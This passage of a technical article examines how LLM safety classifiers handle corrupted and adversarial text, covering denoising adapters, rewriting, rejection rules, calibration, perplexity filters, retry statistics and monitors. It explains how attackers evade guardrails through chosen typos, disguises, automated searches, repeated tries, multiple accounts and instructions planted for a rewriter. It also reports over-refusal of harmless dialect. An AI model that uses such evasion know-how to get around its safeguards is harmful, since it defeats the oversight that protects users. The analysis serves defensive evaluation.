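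Gamma-Guard also adjusts the model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, and filters out rapid variation in the first few layers. Llama Guard's own parameters stay frozen. Lv and colleagues report that the additions together make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters and add about 2% to its running time.

Training used 600 examples, half original and half attacked, and pushed the modified classifier's verdicts towards those of the original Llama Guard. For attacked texts, the target is presumably the original's verdict on the clean version, because copying its verdict on the attacked version would preserve any mistake the attack caused.

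Lv and colleagues tested 12 published attack methods on three sets of prompts, with 100 examples for each combination. The table shows the average results for Llama Guard 3 8B across the 12 attacks.

| Prompt set | Attacked, original model | Attacked, Gamma-Guard | Clean, original model | Clean, Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
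| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |

Accuracy was at least 90% in 27 of the 36 combinations. The lowest were 66% and 73%, both for attacks that reword whole sentences. A rival defence that Lv and colleagues adapted from chat models averaged about 70%.

Correcting the embeddings explains only part of the gain. With that correction alone, accuracy on five of the attacks was between 58% and 72%. Adding the attention adjustment at every fifth layer raised it to between 94% and 98%. The best-performing version therefore does more than denoise, because it also changes how the classifier weighs the words.

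The clean results are hard to interpret because of how Lv and colleagues chose the labels. They kept a label only where Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check agreed. Llama Guard 3 was therefore certain to score 100% on clean text, since the test left out any prompt it got wrong. The older Llama Guard 2 also scored 100% on all three sets, although it wasn't used to choose the labels, which suggests that the remaining prompts were easy. The adapter's loss of 8 points on easy prompts is a bad sign. On harder ones, it could lose more or correct some of the original model's errors.

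The results also don't separate missed attacks from false alarms. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure false alarms. The other two sets presumably included some harmless prompts, so Gamma-Guard probably doesn't just flag whatever looks odd. But operators often limit false alarms to 1% or 0.1%, and Gamma-Guard would exceed those limits if even a small part of the 8-point loss came from flagging harmless messages.

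The test attacks also closely resemble the training attacks: both add suffixes, substitute words and reword sentences, starting from the same three prompt sets. Lv and colleagues don't say that they kept the training and test prompts separate. Their experiment shows that 600 examples are enough to teach a classifier to resist familiar attacks, but it is weak evidence about held-out ones. They also don't report a test against an attacker who knew about the adapter and searched for ways around it. The image results above are a reason to expect a sizeable drop in such a test, but we can't infer its size from a different kind of model.

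The original model scored near zero in Lv and colleagues' test, where the attacks include searches for wording that makes a model fail. Ordinary typos involve no such search, and in the Joint Research Centre study, Llama Guard 3 8B still caught 80% of unsafe prompts with the worst typo for each prompt. An operator whose users mostly make typos has much less to gain from Gamma-Guard than the table suggests, and would still face its drawback on clean text.

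### Rewriting the text

The other way to use a learned denoiser on text is to produce a corrected message that people and classifiers can both read. A spelling model does this by weighing how common each possible original is against how likely it is to have produced the text that arrived. If $x$ is the received text and $c$ is a candidate original, the model chooses

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; P(c)\,P(x \mid c)$$

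Since $P(c)$ covers the whole sentence, the model can use context that a dictionary lookup doesn't use. It can choose "kill a process" over "kiln a process" when the sentence mentions a frozen program, and it can change "form" to "from" where the grammar requires it.

A general-purpose language model can go further if the operator asks it to restate each message in plain, standard language. It may undo leetspeak, translate mixed languages and spell out slang without anyone listing the substitutions. It might even make a veiled request explicit, though recognizing such requests is much of the classifier's job. Each message also needs an extra call to a model that may be larger than the classifier.

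The same formula shows how a denoiser can erase the harmful part of a message. In an invented example, a garbled word could be either harmful or harmless, and the characters are five times as likely to have come from the harmful word. If the harmless word is 20 times as common in the denoiser's training text, the harmless reading is still four times as likely overall. The denoiser writes the harmless word, and its output gives the classifier no sign of the 20% chance that the word was harmful. Because harmful requests are rare in ordinary writing, a denoiser trained on it will tend to make doubtful messages look more innocent than they are. Giving the classifier both readings would preserve the evidence of possible harm.

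A language model used as a denoiser can also remove harmful content before the classifier sees it. Many chat models are trained to avoid such content, so one may soften a dangerous request while rewriting it, or leave out the dangerous detail. This is fairly safe only if the protected model also receives the softened version. The message may also contain instructions addressed to the rewriter, and if the rewriter follows them, the sender controls what the classifier reads.

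A rewriter can also cause false positives by inventing content. When it expands a vague message, it may give it a sinister meaning the sender didn't intend, and the classifier will then flag words the rewriter added. People who write in dialect, or in a language the rewriter handles badly, are likely to be wrongly flagged more often because more of their text looks as if it needs repair.

Fixed rules also make mistakes, but an operator can list the characters that a rule changes and undo the change if it causes trouble. A learned rewriter adds little for invisible characters and known look-alikes, which Shill and Nandi's rules restored almost perfectly. It is more useful for misspellings whose correction depends on context and for disguises that aren't in any table.

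An operator can measure both kinds of damage by running the classifier on the same labelled messages with and without the rewriter. Unsafe messages flagged only in raw form show what the rewriter erased, and safe messages flagged only after rewriting show what it added. The sample should include both clean and corrupted messages.

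## When is rejecting an input worth its cost?

Some messages remain doubtful even after cleaning. Rejecting them prevents some errors, but someone else then has to handle the messages. Rejection is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay and extra work it causes.

### What can happen to a rejected message

| Action | Cost to a harmless sender | Effect on a harmful sender |
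|---|---|---|
| Block | gets no answer | gets no answer, can try something else |
| Ask for a rephrase | has to write the message again | gets another attempt |
| Send to a larger model | waits slightly longer | has to fool a stronger classifier |
| Send to a person | waits longer, and a stranger reads the message | has to fool a human |

A sender can't tell whether a message was blocked because the classifier was uncertain or because it labeled the message harmful. An operator who leaves rejected messages out of the false positive rate will therefore understate how often the system blocks harmless messages.

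Some operators can't send messages to a person for review. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft paper on predicting guardrail errors, points out that major AI platforms offer settings that keep no user data or restrict who may read it. Under those settings, only another model can review the messages, and sometimes even a model can't.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing between these actions goes back to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best way to trade errors against the cost of rejection, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, given everything the classifier knows about it. A missed harmful message costs $C_m$, a wrongly blocked harmless one costs $C_b$, and a review costs $C_r$. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are

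$$\text{allow: } p\,C_m \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)\,C_b \qquad \text{review: } C_r$$

The rule is to take the cheapest action. Review is cheaper than allowing when $p$ is above $C_r/C_m$, and cheaper than blocking when $p$ is below $1 - C_r/C_b$, so it is the best choice when

$$\frac{C_r}{C_m} < p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_b}$$

Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a wrong block and 0.2 for a review. Review is then best when the probability of harm is between 0.002 and 0.8.

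| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | allow |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | review |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | review |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | block |

Without a review option, the operator would switch from allowing to blocking at a probability of 1/101, or about 0.01. Review reduces the expected cost most at that probability, because allowing and blocking both have an expected cost of about 0.99. A review that cost more than 0.99 would never be the best choice. When both kinds of error cost 1, this limit is 0.5, because a classifier that picks the more likely label is wrong at most half the time. For this reason, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) assume a rejection cost below 0.5 in *ATRO*, a method for training classifiers that can reject inputs.

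The lower limit of 0.002 is very cautious, but it can catch attacks that receive low scores. Most classifiers would call a message with a 5% chance of harm safe. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a small guardrail that, at its default threshold of 0.25, missed all 60 prompts from an unfamiliar attack that splits a request into parts. Their average score was 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. With the costs above, all 60 would have gone to review.

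Lowering the cost of review widens the range of probabilities for which review is the best choice. If a larger model can do the review at a cost of 0.01, that range runs from 0.0001 to 0.99. This is much of the reason that deployed safeguards use cascades.

But reviewers make mistakes, and these matter more than the fixed cost of the review. If a reviewer misjudges 5% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, the expected cost of a review rises to $0.2 + 5p + 0.05(1-p)$. The range of $p$ where review is the best choice then shrinks to between 0.0026 and 0.126. Above 0.126, blocking the message has a lower expected cost than risking that the reviewer lets it through.

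Checking the protected model's reply reduces the cost of missing a harmful prompt. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on both prompts and replies. With one automated attack on Mistral 7B, Llama Guard missed 33% of the harmful prompts, but only 13% got past both checks. If the same proportion held elsewhere, the cost of passing a harmful prompt would fall from 100 to about 39, and the lower limit for review would rise from 0.002 to 0.005.

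### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the messages with a score of 0.05 are harmful. Suppose a classifier scores each message in a disguised group at 0.001, but 5% of them are harmful. Under the rule, the system allows them at an apparent expected cost of 0.1 each. Their real expected cost is 5 each, which is 25 times the cost of a review.

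Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the problem in nine guardrail models. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If $B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$ and $N$ is the total number, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

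WildGuard, the best model for prompts, had an average error of 14.4 percentage points across seven datasets. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%, though many were wrong.

Calibration was worse on prompts from jailbreak attacks. WildGuard still labelled them well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9 points. At that F1, at most about 13% of its labels were wrong, so overconfidence can't account for most of the calibration error. WildGuard must also have given low confidence to many correct labels, so a rule that sends low-confidence messages to review would have sent many that didn't need it.

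Liu and colleagues also fed the models a prompt containing only a space. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, and the original Llama Guard gave it 75.5%. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability fell to 18.2%, although the prompt contained no request. Scores that change this much because of a single token are likely to be unreliable on garbled text too.

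Adjusting the scores afterwards helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant to make them less extreme, and it lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4 to 14.0 points. Contextual calibration rescales the probabilities by the model's answer to an empty input. It lowered Llama Guard 3's error from 16.1 to 15.4 points but raised WildGuard's to 24.1.

An operator doesn't need calibrated probabilities if the scores still rank messages in roughly the right order. Faulkner and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They trained separate "correctness models" to estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict on a message was right, given both the message and the verdict, and tested each model on a dataset it had not seen in training. Even the best calibration error was poor, at about 20 points. But the strongest model, built on Microsoft's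 Phi-4, still ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the guardrail.

The operator can then set the cut-off from measured errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for question answering that measures the error rate at each cut-off on a labelled set, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. The labelled set should contain the kinds of corruption the operator expects. As with limits on false alarms, a strict target needs a large set. A limit of 0.2%, for example, needs about 1,500 allowed examples with no harmful ones among them.

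### Signals for deciding what to reject

**Low confidence** is the simplest signal, since the classifier already produces it. It fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, as image classifiers often are under attack. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and then rejected the images with the lowest confidence, using a cut-off that lost at most 5% of the correctly classified images. Accuracy on the attacked images was 0.22% before rejection and 0.18% on the images that remained. For a network trained to resist attacks, rejection raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%. Rejecting images by the probability the network gave to the true label, which is unavailable in practice, would have raised it to 88.8%. Pang and colleagues therefore trained an extra output to estimate that probability.

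**Distance from the training data** can flag an unfamiliar message even when the classifier is confident about it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guardrail on GPT-2 that represents each message as a list of numbers $f(x)$. For each class $c$, safe or unsafe, they computed the average $\mu_c$ of the training messages and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to a class is

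$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Yang and colleagues flag a message as unfamiliar if it is far from both classes. They count a deviation as large only if the training messages rarely vary in that direction. This method caught 95.5% of jailbreak prompts from attacks the guardrail hadn't trained on, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. They used the flags to decide when to update the guardrail, but an operator could also use them to reject messages.

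Those figures would be worse in ordinary traffic. If the test had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar prompts, the guardrail flagged about 3% of the familiar ones. At that rate, in a service where one message in 1,000 is a new kind of attack, only about 3% of flagged messages would be attacks. The training also included other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text, which gave the guardrail some information about what to flag.

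**Perplexity** can reveal improbable text. For a message of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes the two usual filters, one that scores the whole message and one that scores short stretches of it. If 90 tokens of a message have a perplexity of 20 and ten garbled ones have a perplexity of 20,000, the whole message scores only 40. A filter that examines ten tokens at a time would easily find the garbled stretch.

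Perplexity filters work well against machine-made suffixes, which often look like gibberish, but not against fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, for six chat models at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that harmless prompts often have fairly high perplexity while handwritten jailbreaks have low perplexity, so the filter's ranking is nearly the reverse of what it should be.

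**Disagreement between altered copies** can reveal an attack because many attacks fail after small edits. The system makes several copies of a message, changes a few characters or words in each, and classifies them all. If the verdicts differ, it rejects the message. Researchers have also tried this kind of consistency check on the decision model Laya. Ten copies require ten runs of the classifier, which is a lot of computation for a check on every message.

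This signal also has trouble with fluent attacks, because changing a few letters of a story doesn't change the request it contains. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that deletes up to half of a prompt from the end, a piece at a time, and runs a safety filter on what remains. In 1,800 records, the filter always gave the shortened versions of a prompt the same verdict. A rule that rejected prompts when the verdicts disagreed would have rejected none of them, including the 91 successful jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues counted among the prompts the filter missed.

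Attacks succeeded slightly more often with voting over ten copies of the input, each with random character changes, than with no defence (15.2% against 13.3%). That difference may well be chance, since the measured success rate against one model was 13 points lower with the perplexity filter than with no defence, even though the filter never flagged anything.

### Corrupted inputs and misclassified inputs

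Perplexity and distance mostly indicate whether a message is unusual, but an operator who wants fewer errors needs to know whether the classifier will get it wrong. Unusualness and classifier error often don't coincide. The misspelled question about the frozen program is easy to classify despite its corruption, and a classifier can easily miss a harmful request contained in a fluent story.

Rejecting every attacked input can throw away correct answers, because a classifier may still read some of those inputs correctly. Early work on image classifiers often treated attacked inputs and misclassified inputs as the same. Pang and colleagues argued against this in 2021, noting that networks trained to resist attacks classified more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

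*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) tested rejecting images that looked unlikely for every class, using CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, at five levels of severity. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Images | Accuracy without rejection | Share rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Rejected images the classifier had right |
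|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest damage | 87.6% | 29.9% | 97.9% | 64% |
| Medium damage | 74.0% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 52% |
| Heaviest damage | 54.1% | 67.6% | 84.7% | 39% |

Accuracy on the remaining images is high, but at the lightest level of damage nearly two thirds of the rejections were unnecessary. The method rejected only 4.2% of undamaged images.

Rejecting corrupted inputs could waste more correct verdicts with text guardrails. In Oblakov and colleagues' Russian test, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B was wrong on about 9% of the corrupted messages. A system that rejected all of them would have given up about ten correct verdicts for every wrong one it avoided. That may still be worthwhile if misses do enough harm, but a signal that identifies the misjudged 9% would be much better. A disguise can still count as evidence of harm by raising $p$ in Chow's rule.

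The correctness models that Faulkner and colleagues trained predict the classifier's errors directly. Such models are usually scored by accepting the verdicts that look most reliable and rejecting the rest. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces this trade-off to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

Faulkner and colleagues tested Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on 13 datasets, and the three guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of cases overall. With the best correctness model for each guardrail, an operator could keep 38% to 52% of verdicts at a 15% error rate, or 24% to 36% at a 10% error rate. The 10% limit would mean rejecting 64% to 76% of messages, which is unworkable for a chatbot. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer hard cases than these datasets, which consist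 largely of attacks. But the researchers chose the cut-offs using the test results, so an operator who had to choose one beforehand might do worse.

The best error predictor in the study was a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.4, with ten worked examples in its prompt. It correctly predicted whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right in 84% of cases, while Granite Guardian was right in 58%. When there are only two labels, anyone who knows that a verdict is wrong also knows the right one. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a better classifier, and an operator who could afford to run it on every message could use its verdicts instead of Granite Guardian's.

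A similar doubt applies to systems that learn to reject during training. Kato and colleagues trained a classifier and its rejection rule together against an attacker who could target both. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that when language models learn to abstain, most of the apparent gain comes from better answers and little from better choices about when to abstain. It cites Feng and colleagues (2023) for a similar result in classification. A fair test of a rejection method should therefore compare it with a plain confidence cut-off applied to the same improved classifier.

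### Who bears the cost

Chow's rule uses a single penalty for a wrongly blocked message, but a system rejects some people more often than others, and a rejection burdens some people more. A perplexity filter holds back text to which a language model assigns low probability, which will often include messages from people who are still learning the language or who dictate to software that mishears their accent. Someone who types with an eye tracker may need several minutes to rewrite a message that another person could retype in seconds.

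Dialect is better studied. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites work from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 AI systems on *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic. One system with extra safety measures refused questions about the meaning of everyday, inoffensive Iraqi words as policy violations, but answered all the questions in standard Arabic. That system was a general language model, and the test measured refusals by the whole product, which may not have come from a separate safety classifier.

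False-alarm rates alone can mislead about which users a classifier serves worst. Sabadin and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on hate-speech tests in 11 languages. It flagged 19.9% of harmless test cases in Hindi written with Latin letters, the lowest rate of any language, but missed 77.1% of the implicit hate, compared with 8.6% in English. Its AUROC there was 0.54, so its scores were almost useless for choosing which messages to review. The model wasn't built to moderate hate speech and may do better on requests to a chatbot.

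Audits can miss the burden of rejection. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined tools that measure bias in the text of a model's replies. One common toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and a language model acting as judge flagged a refusal as a possible harm in about one case in 15. A group that the system refuses more often can therefore appear to receive less biased treatment. An operator can avoid this error by counting rejections separately for each language and dialect.

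Rejecting inputs also creates work for reviewers. If a service receives a million messages a day, sends 1% to review and needs two minutes for each, the reviews take 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. An attacker with a script can double the queue with almost no effort by sending doubtful messages.

As the queue grows, each review takes longer to arrive and costs more. In the worked example, once the cost passes 0.99, the operator does better with a single threshold near 0.01. Messages between 0.002 and 0.01 then pass without review, and the system blocks everything above 0.01, including many harmless messages that a reviewer would have cleared. A system that allows messages whenever the queue is full is worse, because an attacker can fill the queue and then send the harmful request. Limiting the number of reviews per account would help, but an attacker may have many accounts.

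### When a retry is cheap

Asking for a rephrase avoids the queue. Suppose it costs a harmless sender 0.1, and 5% of harmful senders get through on the second attempt. The expected cost is then

$$0.1(1-p) + 0.05 \times 100\,p = 0.1 + 4.9p$$

With the other values unchanged, asking is best when $p$ is between about 0.001 and 0.02, and review is best from about 0.02 to 0.8. If half of harmful senders got through on the second attempt, asking would almost never be best. Asking for a retry therefore does little harm only if retrying is easy for harmless senders and unlikely to help harmful ones.

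The calculation also assumes that a harmless sender succeeds the second time. This is reasonable after a typo or a bad scan, but doubtful when the sender's dialect caused the rejection, because the next message will probably be in the same dialect. The Iraqi questions got the same refusal every time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that once Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, had refused to assess a tweet, it was more likely to refuse again when asked repeatedly. After one failed retry, a system should send the message to review instead of asking again.

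Rejection is easiest to justify when missing a harmful input could have grave consequences and the sender can easily supply a better copy. A chatbot that screens for requests about biological weapons can reasonably hold back a message on that subject that it can't read. A software agent that receives a garbled document can often fetch it again without involving a person. Rejection is much harder to justify on a crisis line, where a badly typed message may come from someone in danger and a request to rephrase could end the conversation.

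An operator who rejects a message also has to decide how much of the reason to explain. Telling the sender that the message mixes two alphabets helps an honest person fix it quickly, but it also tells an attacker which trick to stop using.

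## What changes when an adversary chooses the corruption?

A classifier that correctly classifies text with almost any typo can still fail against someone who searches for one it gets wrong. Good results on random corruption are therefore weak evidence about deliberate corruption, whether the operator cleans the text, rejects it or classifies it as it is.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a message with true label $y$, and $T$ the set of changes that someone might make to the message. Average risk is the error rate when the change $t$ is random:

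$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{t}\big(f(t(x)) \neq y\big)\Big]$$

Worst-case risk is the share of messages for which at least one allowed change causes an error:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(t(x)) \neq y \ \text{for some } t \in T\big)$$

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful messages, and a single typo can produce 200 versions of each. For 60 of the messages, the classifier misses two of the 200 versions, and for the other 40 it misses none. It misses 120 of 20,000 versions, so its average risk is 0.6%. But an attacker who can find the versions it misses gets 60 of the 100 messages through, so the classifier's worst-case risk is 60%.

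Random testing can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

The two risks are still related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated the relationship for a linear image classifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the classifier wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies, the distance to the nearest error is

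$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so random noise of that strength typically moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. An attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as large, because all of it can go in the one direction that matters.

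Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to matching this formula. Training on noisy images improved both kinds of robustness, but the formula implies that errors on noisy images must become extremely rare before the worst case improves much. Doubling $d$ at the same noise level would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Text changes in whole characters, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the same kind of gap exists. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that a single chosen typo could change a model's decision even at a probability of 0.9999.

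Many attackers can alter only part of an input, which puts them somewhere between random noise and the worst case. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives bounds for this case, which depend on how many dimensions the attacker controls. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes training classifiers to withstand most changes rather than all of them, which takes much less computing than adversarial training. That goal is sensible for accidental typos but poor for deliberate disguises, because attackers look for the few remaining failures.

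### Choosing the weak point and knowing the defence

An attack made for a particular system can work far better than the attacks its developers already knew about. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The test covered agent hijacking rather than safety classifiers, and the attacks placed malicious instructions in material the agents read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on other tasks, so they weren't just tuned to the test cases.

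An attacker who knows about a cleaning step can treat the cleaner and the classifier as one system. If $g$ is the cleaner and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker needs a change $t$ for which $f(g(t(x)))$ is safe. This could be a disguise that the cleaner leaves alone, or one that it turns into something harmless. The re-evaluations of diffusion purification described earlier show how much robustness a defence can lose when attackers plan for it this way.

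Cleaning takes some choices away from the attacker. If 34 disguised versions of a message all normalise to the same text, a deterministic classifier that reads only this text gives them all the same verdict, so the attacker gains nothing by trying more than one.

Keeping the cleaner secret gives little protection. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know how a defence works, and relying on a secret only if the operator can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each message can meet both conditions, but a table of look-alike characters fails the second because attackers can work out what it covers by trial and error.

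### Retries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, the probability that at least one of 34 tries succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{34}$, or about 83%. The attacker has a better than even chance after 14 tries. Reducing the chance per try to 1% lowers the probability of success within 34 tries to 29%, but 174 tries bring it back to 83%. An attacker therefore needs about five times as many tries when the classifier is five times as hard to fool, which is a small obstacle for someone with a script.

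Measured success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the two, using results from CAISI, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These results all come from tests of whether planted instructions can take over a model, so the rates themselves don't apply to safety classifiers.

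| Model attacked | Success on one try | Tries | Success by the formula | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The likely reason is that some requests are much harder to get through than others. If half of all requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%. But after 34 tries, about 49% of requests will have succeeded, rather than the 83% expected if every request had a 5% chance, and more tries can't raise the figure above 50%.

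Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for probabilities. If its parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the success rate after a large number $N$ of tries is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

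where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly retries pay off. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, making ten times as many tries reduces the share of requests that still fail by about 60%.

Using this model, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the usual extrapolation. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the 15th. A defender who ranks attacks by single tries can therefore prioritize the wrong one.

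Testers can also exaggerate the effect of retries by counting useless answers as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, without any special attack prompt. Every request got at least one answer with no refusal phrase, but some of those answers were incoherent. A manual check found real success on about 42% of the requests, which is still a high rate for repeated asking alone.

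### What limits the adversary

An attacker can disguise a message only to the extent that the protected model can still use it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that attacks that bypass a model's safeguards often make its answers worse as well. This limit is weakening as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on five benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance under attack, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

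Attacks that added more text to a request tended to degrade the answers more, and some elaborate encodings that got past Anthropic's deployed classifier reduced the model's performance by about a third. But the strongest attack, produced by an automated search, evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced performance by less than 5%. The versions that evaded the classifier most effectively degraded the answers no more than the others did.

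The loss in performance may be larger for work with many steps. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, some of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. An operator can't rely on this loss, though, because Zhu and colleagues expect it to be smaller in future models.

Attackers also risk being noticed, because trial and error produces many similar messages. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The probability of succeeding before the account closes is

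$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 0.34$$

Without the account closures, the attacker would eventually succeed almost every time. With three accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises back up to about 72%, so this protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes defences that look for similar queries, and notes that attackers can evade those that track single accounts by using several. These defences can also flag harmless users who send many similar inputs, such as stills from a security camera. Normalising messages before comparing them should make this monitoring easier, since differently disguised copies of a request may become identical.

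*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough of its requests look suspicious. When cyberattacks were split across accounts in simulated traffic, the monitor caught them about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which matters for a large public service.

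### Is a manipulated input easier to spot than to classify?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is unlimited, a defense that can reject manipulated messages and withstands changes up to a given size can be turned into one that classifies every message and withstands changes half that size. Rejecting manipulated messages is therefore easier only by that factor of two, even though the operator doesn't have to work out what they say.

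A detector here is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on a message at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original message correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. A system that rejects everything fails this test, because it rejects the original too. If $d$ measures distance and $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$, the detector's robust risk is

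$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \text{reject}\} \ \text{for some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

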